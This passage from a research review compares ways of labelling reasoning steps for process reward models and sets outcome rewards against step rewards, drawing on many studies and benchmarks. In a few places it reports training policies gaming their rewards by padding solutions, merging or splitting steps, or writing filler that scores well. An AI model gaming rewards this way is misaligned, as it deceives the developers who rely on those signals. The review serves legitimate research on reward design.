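| Rule | A step gets a plus if | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-error | everything up to and including it is correct | + | − | − | − | − |
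| Local | it follows from the problem and the earlier steps | + | − | + | + | + |
| Value | a completion can still reach the right answer | + | + | + | + | + |
| Propagation | it neither makes an error nor rests on an uncorrected one | + | − | − | + | + |

DeepMind applied the first-error rule in 2022, treating everything from the first "major mistake" onwards as incorrect. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, still use the rule for their main method. They label the solution so far instead of the single step, because they consider it ill-defined whether an individual step after an error is correct.

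Under the local rule, step 3 is correct because 340 + 58 = 398. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang et al., 2025) defines a good step in roughly this way, as one that is correct and logical and that follows from the steps before it. But it discards everything after the first bad step, so it never has to label a line like step 3.

Monte Carlo labelling follows the value rule and typically gives five pluses here, because a hard label is positive if even one completion corrects the slip. The propagation rule comes from *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), which proposed it for long chains of thought.

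### What each rule would teach a policy

Suppose each plus counts as 1, each minus counts as −1, and the reward is the average over all steps. We can compare the solution above with one that is correct from the start (340, 68, 408) and one that stops at 398. The value labels for the one that stops at 398 are +, + and −, because a finished wrong answer can't be corrected.

| Rule | Correct from the start | Corrected to 408 | Stops at 398 |
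|---|---|---|---|
| First-error | 1.00 | −0.60 | −0.33 |
| Local | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Value | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Propagation | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.33 |

Under the first-error rule, the policy gets more reward for stopping at a wrong answer than for fixing it, so training would discourage self-correction. Adding 1 to the reward for a correct final answer would reverse this, but the steps that made the correction would still count against the solution.

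The local rule rewards valid inference, even from a false premise. It also gives the last step a plus whether the total is 398 or 408, so scoring only the last step doesn't distinguish the two answers. The value rule doesn't penalize a mistake that the policy usually catches. That is harmless if only the answer matters, but it doesn't reward the policy for writing reasoning that a reader could rely on. The propagation rule scores avoiding the mistake highest, and fixing it higher than leaving it.

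Scoring a solution by its lowest step score, as Cheng and colleagues did to stop their policies from padding solutions, removes most of these differences. Under every rule except value, the corrected solution and the one that stops at 398 both contain a step labelled minus, so they score the same.

### Dead ends, guesses and needless checks

Suppose the model first tries to write 17 × 24 as a difference of two squares. It computes the midpoint of 17 and 24, which is 20.5, then drops the method because 20.5 is awkward to square, and returns to 17 × 20. All four rules give pluses because every statement is true, even though the detour contributed nothing to the answer. The method may still have been worth trying, since it is quick for a product like 19 × 21.

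A dead end should be judged by what the model knew when it chose that path, which correctness doesn't cover. OpenAI's neutral label came close to covering it, because it applied to valid steps that made no progress. The *VersaPRM* labelling instructions count irrelevant steps as bad, so a strict labeller could reject the detour, and the method would then discard the successful derivation that follows it.

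A guess that the model later verifies causes a different problem. If the model writes "perhaps 408" and then confirms it by dividing 408 by 17, the guess was correct but had no support at the time. It gets a plus under the value rule and a minus under the local one. A labeller who has read the whole solution knows that the guess worked out, but most PRMs score a step from the preceding text alone, so they may be unable to predict labels made with hindsight.

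Recomputing 17 × 20 and getting 340 again is correct, but *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) lists redundant steps as structural errors, alongside missing prerequisites and circular reasoning. Penalising redundant checks would make solutions shorter, but whether a check will find something is unclear until it is done, and step 4 in the example begins as such a check. Rewarding every check, however, would encourage the model to pad its solutions.

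Some segments, such as "Wait" or "Let me think", make no claim. A rule that only penalises errors labels these segments positive, and even "Thank you" scored well when Cheng and colleagues' policy produced it. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) partly solves this by dividing steps into ordinary steps, error detections and fixes. An error detection states that the previous step is wrong, so a labeller can check whether it is.

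*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) labels segments by function, such as proposing, deducing, verifying and backtracking, rather than by correctness. These labels describe a dead end well, but they don't indicate whether exploring it was a good idea.

### Where a step begins and ends

All these labels also depend on how someone divides the text into steps. If steps 2 to 4 were a single paragraph, it would contain both a mistake and its correction, and a labeller could justify either a positive or a negative label.

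Steps are usually separated at blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates them this way too, but acknowledges that researchers have done little to validate any method of dividing reasoning into steps. Luo and colleagues had noticed that many of Math-Shepherd's steps were not coherent units.

Other groups use particular phrases to mark where steps begin. *ATTNPO* (2026) starts new steps at words such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore", and keeps segments that open with "Wait" separate from the preceding text because they are often redundant checks. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found "Wait" too frequent and ambiguous and used "Alternatively" instead. Later in the paper, it defines the first step as the first 512 tokens, to control costs, and scores it with a PRM that divides text at blank lines.

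*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a language model to divide the text into pieces that must reproduce the original exactly when joined, then sorts the pieces into eight categories. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* points out that a step in a derivation is very different from a step in the execution of a program, so even a good method for mathematics may not transfer.

Step boundaries made little difference in one small test by Yang and colleagues, in which four PRMs chose among ten solutions to each 2024 AIME problem. Dividing the solutions at reflection words instead of blank lines changed no PRM's score by more than one problem out of 30. Boundaries probably matter more in training, where policies have raised their rewards both by merging and by splitting steps.

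### Self-correcting solutions mislead older PRMs

Yang and colleagues collected two sets of solutions with right final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the solutions contained mistakes and corrected them. They then measured how often three public PRMs judged the solutions correct:

| PRM (7B) | Error-free solutions | Self-correcting solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.98 | 0.88 |
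| Math-Shepherd | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Skywork | 0.93 | 0.59 |

A PRM that follows the first-error rule should reject every self-correcting solution, so it would score zero on the second set even if it located every mistake. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the PRMs misjudged individual steps, but it does show that a PRM following this rule is unsuitable for choosing among solutions that backtrack.

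Math-Shepherd's PRM did worst even though it was trained on value labels, which should tolerate corrected mistakes. A likely reason is that the model used to complete its training solutions in 2023 rarely corrected itself, so few completions succeeded after a mistake.

Yang and colleagues built their own training data around two rules. A step is wrong if it builds on an earlier error ("error propagation"), and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach ("error cessation"). To get coherent steps, they removed the line breaks from about 2,000 long solutions, had a language model divide the text again, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write in that format.

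OpenAI's o1 then labelled the model's solutions using the two rules. Human checkers accepted both the label and the stated reason for 96.3% of steps, compared with 66.8% when GPT-4o did the labelling. The final dataset had 1.7 million labelled steps.

The resulting PRM chose correctly among 64 solutions on 81.6% of the 500 MATH problems, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. On the 2024 AIME, it tied with Math-Shepherd's PRM at 8 problems out of 30. Its F1 for judging individual steps was 0.83, and no other PRM exceeded 0.77. But the labels in that test follow the propagation and cessation rules, so a PRM trained on another definition loses points wherever the definitions differ.

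Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions produced a weaker PRM. With about a million labeled steps from each method, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels solved 76.0% of the MATH problems, and the one trained on o1's labels solved 78.6%. Generating the Monte Carlo labels alone took about 23,000 GPU hours.

Yang and colleagues also had two models, based on Qwen and Llama, complete the same 1,000 partly written solutions. The two models' hard labels agreed on only 79% of steps, and agreement fell as solutions got longer. Some of the disagreement is sampling noise from using few completions, but some is to be expected because a step's value depends on the policy that completes the solution.

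There is weaker evidence that labels after the first error are especially useful. Yang and colleagues trained one PRM on all their labels and another only on labels up to the first error. With 64 solutions per problem, the first scored 79.2% on MATH and the second 78.0%. When they trained the second PRM on extra solutions to match the first's number of labels, it also reached 79.2%. The PRM trained on all labels was ahead on AIME, but only by two problems. The later labels therefore helped mainly by providing more training data per solution.

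### DeltaBench and its separate labels

He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba approached the definition problem differently, by using more than one label. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, contains 1,236 long solutions in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. The solutions come from R1 and two other early reasoning models and average 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 grouped each solution's paragraphs into an average of 16 sections, each covering one subtask.

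Human annotators labelled every section for four things: whether it contains an error, whether it helps reach the right answer, whether it introduces a new strategy, and whether it contains a correct reflection. With these separate labels, a dead end can be marked correct but not useful. About 27% of the reasoning was not useful.

The test requires a model to find every section with an error, not just the first. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1, at 40.8. The best PRM, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, scored 29.2, while Qwen's 72-billion-parameter version scored 26.4 and one of Skywork's PRMs scored 2.2. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much better checkers exist now.

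The F1 scores also understate how well the PRMs ranked sections. A section counted as wrong if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average for the whole dataset. The section that Qwen's smaller PRM scored lowest in each solution contained an error 49% of the time. That PRM had learned something useful about long solutions, but its scores weren't comparable between solutions.

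Liao and colleagues had reasoning models write 64 openings of 512 tokens each, scored them with the same PRM and continued only the best. This reduced computation by up to 70% without lowering accuracy, so a PRM trained on short solutions can still help with long ones.

### Training PRMs on the thinking itself

Reasoning models usually follow their long chain of thought with a short, orderly write-up. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that older PRMs struggle with the chain of thought because they learned from text resembling the write-up. The researchers used each of several PRMs to pick 1,000 training examples from a pool of 59,000 long solutions, then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on each selection.

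| How the examples were chosen | Accuracy on 500 MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 67.8% |
| At random | 68.4% |
| Qwen PRM (72B), scoring the thinking | 77.0% |
| Qwen PRM (72B), scoring the write-up | 77.8% |
| By people | 78.8% |
| ReasonFlux-PRM (7B) | 84.8% |

The mismatch was modest for Qwen's PRM, the strongest older PRM. It did far better than chance even on the thinking, and switching to the write-up gained only four problems.

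ReasonFlux-PRM learns from three scores for each step and one for the whole solution. The first step score measures how close the step's meaning is to that of the corresponding step in the write-up. The second is GPT-4o's judgement of the step's logic and progress, and the third measures how well the step fits with the one before it. For the whole-solution score, a strong model extracts the solution's general strategy, and another model uses it to attempt the problem several times. The score is the share of attempts that succeed.

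Much of this does not measure correctness in any of the four senses. The wrong step "17 × 4 = 58" could score well for similarity because it closely resembles "17 × 4 = 68" in a good write-up. A sensible change of approach breaks with the previous step, so it could score badly for fit. GPT-4o's judgement has to compensate for both problems.

In reinforcement learning, Zou and colleagues combined ReasonFlux-PRM's scores with a verifiable reward. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions, two 7-billion-parameter policies scored 3.8 and 5.0 points higher than with the verifiable reward alone. With Qwen's smaller PRM in place of ReasonFlux-PRM, the gains were 0.8 and 2.2 points. The method averages the step scores and adds the result to a single reward for the whole solution. Every token in a solution therefore still gets the same advantage, and the gains come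 from ranking solutions better rather than from identifying good and bad steps within them.

### Ignoring successes that depend on a correction

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, keep Monte Carlo labelling but change which completions count as successes. If a completion reaches the right answer by explicitly correcting the step being tested, they treat it as a failure for that step. A language model checks the completions for such corrections.

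In the 17 × 24 example, every completion that reaches 408 after step 2 has to replace 58 with 68, so none would count and step 2 would get a minus. Step 3 would also get a minus, since a later step has to replace 398. Steps 4 and 5 would keep their pluses. If the judge catches every correction, the labels match the propagation rule.

Correcting for reflection doesn't help when the completer happens to fail from a correct step. For those cases, Xie and colleagues train a PRM, replace any label that differs strongly from the PRM's prediction, and train again. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored 30.4. Correcting for reflection raised the score to 44.3, and retraining raised it to 57.4. Qwen's PRM of the same size, trained on about twelve times as many solutions, scored 73.5.

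The gain is large, but ProcessBench provides little information about steps after a correction. The final PRM scored 75.9% when choosing among eight solutions, barely above majority voting at 75.8%.

### Scoring only the reasoning still in use

In an appendix, Jia and colleagues suggest removing whatever the model has retracted, then scoring the reasoning that remains. They represent it as a graph in which each node is a premise or conclusion, and arrows show which nodes a conclusion was derived from. The graph contains an error if any conclusion is false or doesn't follow from the nodes leading to it.

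| After step | Conclusions still in use | Contains an error? | Effect of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | no | neutral |
| 2 | 340, 58 | yes | harmful |
| 3 | 340, 58, 398 | yes | neutral |
| 4 | 340, 68 | no | helpful |
| 5 | 340, 68, 408 | no | neutral |

Step 4 replaces 58 and removes the total that depended on it. A step's score is the change in the probability that the graph contains an error, so the step that made the repair gets the credit. A mistake and its correction cancel out when these changes are added up, so a policy could not gain by making errors in order to fix them.

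This also handles several harder cases. An abandoned detour disappears from the graph, "Wait" never enters it, and a guess can become acceptable once a later check supports it. But Jia and colleagues did not test this conceptual proposal. It would also need a model to work out what each "wait" retracts, which can be unclear when a long solution keeps several approaches open.

### How often reflection corrects anything

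The first-error rule would do little harm if models rarely recovered from mistakes. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The study used a language model to find every place where a solution reached a possible final answer, and treated the text after the first such place as reflection.

Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

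These figures understate self-correction. In the 17 × 24 example, the repair counts because the model had already reached 398. If it had noticed the slip right after step 2, there would have been no earlier answer to correct. In addition, many first answers were right, so there was nothing for reflection to fix.

Training on solutions with more reflection still helped. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, and kept the number of training tokens the same. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher when solutions were cut after the sixth answer than after the first, but 3.75 of those points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections.

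Two other studies found limited self-correction. In DeltaBench, 67.8% of reflections did not lead to a right answer, though the researchers had selected solutions likely to contain errors. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million solutions from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and found changes of strategy in about 6%. Those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest, but models may well change strategy more often when a problem is going badly. Telling the models to reconsider when they were uncertain did improve accuracy on the MATH problems by 8.4 points.

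Recovery also depends on the kind of mistake. Liao and colleagues started models' reasoning with a nearly complete solution in which they had changed the correct result by 1 or 10. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a small model distilled from R1, and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. But on a separate benchmark of flawed openings, the drop was at most 11.4% across eight models.

Corrections are therefore uncommon, and the first-error rule mislabels few steps in a typical solution. But the mislabeled steps include successful repairs, which a developer would particularly want to reinforce.

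### Choosing a definition

Each of the four rules gives every step of the 17 × 24 solution a definite label, even after a mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* calls the meaning of correctness ambiguous after the first error. The ambiguity arises because the first-error, local and propagation rules agree up to that point and then diverge. Researchers who stopped labelling at the first error never had to choose between them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, divides step labels into "value" and "correctness", but for long chains of thought "correctness" needs dividing again.

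The right choice depends on the purpose. The first-error rule suits a finished proof, in which no line should be false. The local rule is useful for showing someone which line to fix, since it marks only step 2 in the small example above. Value is useful for choosing which partial solution to continue in a search. The propagation rule is best for judging a chain of thought in which the model may still correct its mistakes, and it gives the most sensible incentives in the example. Dead ends and needless checks require a separate judgement of usefulness, as in DeltaBench.

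The definition of a correct step also has to be explicit. Zeng and colleagues gave their labelling model definitions of good and bad steps along with the right answer, and agreed with 83% of the solutions it marked as correct. When they left out both the definitions and the answer, they agreed with 7%.

It is unclear how much the definition of a correct step matters in reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues used their PRM only to choose solutions and guide a search, and Zou and colleagues gave each solution a single combined reward. Neither experiment tested whether a policy learns to correct itself better when each correction receives a separate reward.

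## 2025–2026: how far outcome rewards alone have gone

A developer who rewards only final results never has to decide what counts as a correct step. DeepSeek trained R1 on mathematics and code this way, and it still uses rule-based checks wherever a program can verify the result, now for models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Outcome rewards clearly work at that scale, but most of the evidence on whether a PRM would have made the models better comes from theory and from experiments with much smaller models.

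### What developers say they reward

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models for different domains, each by fine-tuning and then by GRPO. DeepSeek considers simple rules or test cases enough for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, it dropped the usual reward model, which learns from human preferences to give each response a numerical score. Instead, the policy itself judges responses using written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains its judgements along with its answers. DeepSeek then replaced a final mixed stage of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which teacher models give feedback on text the student has written.

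In September 2026, DeepSeek reported no new training algorithms for its next release. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company put nearly all its effort into generating checkable tasks, each with a reference solution and a reward signal, and into building environments for agents. It also filtered the tasks and calibrated their difficulty. It attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to this work.

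*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) groups Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B with R1 as models that learned from rule-based rewards without step-level supervision.

| Model | Reward for checkable tasks | Reward for other tasks | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | answer checks and unit tests | learned reward models, used briefly | tried early and dropped |
| QwQ-32B | rule-based, according to Feng and colleagues | – | none, according to Feng and colleagues |
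| DeepSeek-V4 | rules and test cases | model judge with written criteria | none described |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | reward signals generated with the tasks | – | none described |

Moonshot also left PRMs out of Kimi k1.5. "Outcome rewards alone" accurately describes the reasoning stage of these models' training, but their full training also uses judges, preference data and teacher models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full accounts of the rewards they use to train their frontier models, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them trains on step scores. Feng and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet among models whose reasoning comes from "pure RL training", but the page they cite dates from 2023, before that model existed.

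### Why a reward at the end can be enough

In GRPO, a group of solutions to the same problem is informative only if some succeed and some fail. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and writes G solutions, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed group, 16 solutions | Mixed group, 64 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
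| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

A policy can therefore learn from problems it nearly always gets wrong. R1-Zero solved 15.6% of AIME problems before training. For a problem with that success rate, a group of 16 sampled answers includes both correct and incorrect ones about 93% of the time. Each update raises the success rate, which makes the next mixed group more likely.

Averaging over many solutions shows which steps deserve credit, even when a single group with mixed outcomes doesn't. Suppose the policy chooses equally often between two ways of starting a problem, and succeeds 30% of the time after the first and 10% after the second, for an average of 20%. Any single success may have begun with the worse opening. But on average, solutions with the better opening score 0.10 above the mean and the others score 0.10 below it, so the updates gradually favour the better opening. After about 84 solutions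 with that opening, its average lead over the mean reaches two standard errors.

Useful habits also recur across problems. A policy that checks its multiplication does so on thousands of questions, so the credit for checking builds up over the training set.

If one step shifts the chance of success a tenth as much as another, this averaging needs about a hundred times as many solutions to detect its effect. A PRM with accurate scores could identify the step from far fewer.

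### When every attempt fails

GRPO gets no training signal from a problem when every attempt fails. This happened on almost half of the MATH training problems for the smaller VeriGate policy.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) directly varied a model's initial success rate. In one task, the model had to produce a particular line from a film, and in another, it had to solve an AIME problem that asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines, with 67 and 51 points. The lines share the origin, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

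The sparse reward credited only complete success. For the film line, the dense reward measured how close the text came to the target. For the AIME problem, a language model gave partial credit for any of five parts of the correct solution, with sharply higher rewards for later parts.

| Task and model | Before training | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film line, Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | – |
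| Film line, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | nearly 50% |
| Film line, Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | – |
| AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Same, after fine-tuning on the solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Same, after fine-tuning against the solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 8-billion-parameter model failed where a smaller one succeeded, so the initial success rate mattered more than size. But the initial rate doesn't explain everything, because two of the models started at 3.5% and 3.9%, and with a sparse reward one finished at 99.9% and the other at 10.2%.

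The rise to 92.2% shows how much an accurate step reward can add. It does not show that a learned PRM would add as much, because Clay and colleagues designed the reward for a single problem with a known solution, then trained and tested on that problem, a setup they call idealised. The fifth row also suggests a simpler remedy, since fine-tuning on the solution first let the sparse reward reach 85.9%. Developers can often avoid the difficulty this way, or by choosing easier problems or sampling more solutions.

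A theoretical result explains why the gap can be so large. Imagine a lock with ten dials of ten digits each. If it only opens or stays shut, a random guesser faces ten billion combinations. If each dial clicks when it is right, a hundred tries are enough. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a version of this for a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the last layer and each problem has one correct response. With outcome rewards, the number of responses to check grows roughly as

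$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where α is the base model's chance of writing the correct response, ε is the error that remains after training, and γ measures how clearly the right tokens stand apart from the wrong ones. If α is 5%, the first term is only 20. If the base model is no better than random guessing, 1/α grows exponentially with the length of the response. With process rewards, the number grows only in proportion to length. But the process reward in this theory is a perfect check after every token, which no PRM provides.

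Long tasks make outcome rewards harder to learn from, even when some attempts succeed. Clay and colleagues note that a conversation of several turns could easily involve more than 10,000 actions, compared with 250 to 3,000 in well-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning. But R1-Zero learned from solutions of up to 65,536 tokens, so length alone doesn't rule out learning. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a harder case, in which a model acts repeatedly in an environment it can only partly observe. Later results then depend on earlier decisions, and a central problem is working out which decision mattered.

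### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove as their main theorem that, under certain conditions, outcome data is not inherently less informative than step data, up to a factor that depends on the number of steps.

The setting is a fixed dataset of trajectories that some earlier policy produced. A trajectory τ has H steps. At step h the policy is in a state s_h and takes an action a_h, which earns a true reward. Process data records every one of these rewards, while outcome data records only their sum, R. The proposed method fits a model of the step rewards to the totals by least squares:

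$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R \right)^2$$

A developer can then fill in the missing step rewards with the fitted ones and use any algorithm that expects process data. The theorem bounds the error this causes. Let J(π) be the true average total for a policy π, and Ĵ(π) the average total under the fitted rewards. With n trajectories, and leaving out constants and a logarithmic term,

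$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\text{data}}(s_h, a_h)}.$$

Here d is the probability that a policy reaches a state and takes a given action there. The coverage assumption concerns C(π), which is large if π often does something that is rare in the data.

Surprisingly, coverage of single steps is enough. Suppose there are 20 steps with two actions each, and the state is just the step number. The data policy chooses at random, and the policy of interest always takes the first action. At every step, it takes that action twice as often as the data policy, so C is 2. But it produces its full sequence of 20 actions 2²⁰ (about a million) times as often. A simpler argument based on coverage of whole trajectories would give a data requirement proportional to 2²⁰.

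The main worry is that the fitted rewards could be too high early in a trajectory and too low later, so that the errors cancel and the total still looks right. Jia and colleagues show that such cancellation can't hide much error if many trajectories pass through the same states. What happens after a state doesn't depend on how the policy got there, so the data combines each ending with many different beginnings. An error in the ending can cancel the errors in all those beginnings only if the beginnings' errors are nearly equal, in which case the totals are right for every combination.

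This is also why the theorem is less reassuring about language models than its title suggests. A language model's state is usually all the text so far, so two solutions that differ in one early word never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps here essentially reduces to coverage of whole trajectories. In the 20-step example, the last state would contain the 19 earlier choices, and C would be a million rather than 2. The two kinds of data are still formally equivalent, but only because the guarantee for both is now very weak.

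The theorem has other limits too:

- It applies to a fixed dataset, whereas reinforcement learning on language models keeps generating new solutions.
- It counts samples and doesn't show that GRPO or any other practical algorithm would use them well.
- The factor H^{3/2} means that ten times as many steps could require a thousand times as many trajectories for the same guarantee.
- The outcome has to be the sum of the true step rewards. A check of the final answer gives Carl's solution full marks, so step rewards fitted to such checks need not penalise his two sign errors.

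Three of the same researchers took up the first limit in a follow-up, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents an algorithm that explores efficiently with outcome feedback alone under a related coverage condition. But it also presents a two-step problem where outcome feedback requires exponentially more samples than step feedback as the reward function becomes more complex.

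Another result in the 2025 paper supports Setlur and colleagues' argument for rewarding progress rather than value. When progress is measured by any fixed policy μ, the total along a trajectory equals, on average, the trained policy's reward minus μ's. Since μ's reward doesn't change during training, the policy that makes the most progress also has the highest true reward. Maximizing summed value does not guarantee this, and Jia and colleagues construct a case in which the policy with the highest summed value falls short of the true optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

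### Learning to judge steps without step labels

A policy trained on outcomes may also become good at judging reasoning steps, as a PRM does. Feng and colleagues tested several models on ProcessBench. R1 had an average F1 of 83.5 and QwQ-32B had 83.7, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model the same size as QwQ-32B, scored 49.3.

The comparison is uneven because R1 and QwQ-32B could reason at length before giving a verdict. It also does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only imitated R1's output scored 76.7, so a model can learn much of the skill by copying.

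Feng and colleagues provided more direct evidence by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on final answers to about 17,000 problems, with 16 solutions per problem. The model's accuracy and its ProcessBench score rose together. On GSM8K and MATH, most of the ProcessBench gain came in the first 80 updates, ahead of the rise in accuracy. Part of that early gain could reflect the base model learning to follow instructions and complete its answers.

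Models judged solutions better when they could solve the problem themselves. QwQ-32B judged 83% of solutions correctly for problems it could solve and 72% for the others, while an ordinary chat model judged 73% and 31% correctly. Difficult problems make both solving and judging harder, so this link doesn't prove that one skill produces the other. Outcome training is probably not the best way to produce a judge, since a model trained to give step feedback has done better on ProcessBench than one trained to solve problems.

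Qwen's larger PRM was no better overall than majority voting at choosing among R1's and QwQ-32B's solutions to recent competition problems. With 64 solutions per problem, the two methods had identical accuracy for both models on all three contests. The models did slightly better when they ranked their own solutions. QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem out of 30.

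Self-judgement was weakest on the hardest problems. Feng and colleagues list twelve problems that QwQ-32B almost never solved. It approved 174 solutions to these problems, and only 6 (3.4%) were right, hardly better than the 2.3% expected from picking solutions at random. R1 did better on its own list of hard problems, where 18% of the solutions it approved were right, compared with 12% of all its solutions. A policy that judged its own steps would therefore be least reliable on the problems where outcome rewards are scarcest.

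### Comparing the rewards directly

In July 2026, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared process, outcome and mixed rewards in otherwise identical runs. They trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K using GRPO. The process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The table shows accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and the share of 45 sampled solutions with logically sound reasoning:

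| Weight on process / outcome | Accuracy | Sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| 0 / 1 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 49.3% | – |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 57.4% | – |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 / 0 | 63.7% | 22% |

The process reward led by ten points in accuracy, or about 132 problems, but its solutions were the least sound and differed most in length from the references. Both of these latter results are the opposite of those in the abstract. Adding a small outcome reward produced the soundest solutions and lowered accuracy by less than three points.

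This result is limited evidence for PRMs because the experiment didn't use a learned one. It used a program that compared steps with a reference solution, which is much harder to fool than a model. The process reward also used the whole reference solution, while the outcome reward used only the answer. The process reward gave each solution a single number, so every token in a solution still got the same advantage. The benefit probably came from partial credit, which lets the policy learn from groups in which every answer is wrong.

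Palandye and colleagues ran each condition once and call the gap indicative rather than statistically confirmed. A mixture with 10% process reward did worse than no process reward. They attribute this to conflicting signals, though random variation between runs could also explain it.

By contrast, *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the process reward designs the researchers tried helped, with three model sizes and two datasets. They divided solutions into steps by sentences, line breaks or tags, and scored the steps with a language model, with rules that checked intermediate values, or with measures of the policy's uncertainty. They also tried giving process rewards to the reasoning and outcome rewards only to the answer. A plausible step reward for linear algebra was also very different from one for logic, which defeated their aim of a general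 method.

All of these experiments are much smaller than R1. The run with the 0.5-billion-parameter model used about 186,000 solutions, while R1-Zero used 5.3 million. R1-Zero also has more than a thousand times as many parameters. The main positive results since 2024 from training with learned PRMs also come from small policies. DeepMind's 2022 comparison used a much larger policy, but only on grade-school problems.

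### Three claims about process reward models

Discussions of R1 often conflate three claims: that outcome rewards scale, that PRMs add nothing at scale, and that the benefits of PRMs don't justify the resources they require.

There is strong published evidence that outcome rewards scale. R1-Zero improved over more than 10,000 updates on rule-based rewards alone, and DeepSeek has kept such rewards for much larger models. This evidence covers tasks with checkable results and base models that sometimes succeed at them.

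No published experiment shows that PRMs add nothing at scale. DeepSeek itself reported some advantage, though a limited one. The reranking results of Feng and colleagues suggest that one PRM from January 2025 gave strong reasoning models little help, but the researchers didn't use it in training.

There is some support for the claim that PRMs aren't worth their extra computation, mainly DeepSeek's own judgement. But PRIME saved training time with a 7-billion-parameter policy, so the claim doesn't hold everywhere.

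Building a PRM also takes effort that a team could spend on other work. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says that working on better data and environments yields much more than working on new training algorithms. If that is right, a PRM could improve a model and still not be worth building, because the same effort spent on new checkable problems would improve it more.

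## 2022–2026: the safety argument for supervising steps

PRMs also had a safety rationale, which doesn't depend on whether they are the cheapest way to raise accuracy. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun set it out in April 2022 in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published by Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant. OpenAI made a similar case in May 2023, when it announced its PRM800K results. Together, the two give this argument:

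1. Feedback on steps rewards a model for reasoning that people endorse.
2. Feedback on outcomes may reward methods that nobody would approve, as long as the results look good.
3. If feedback on steps also improves performance, developers give up nothing by choosing the safer method.

### What Ought meant by process

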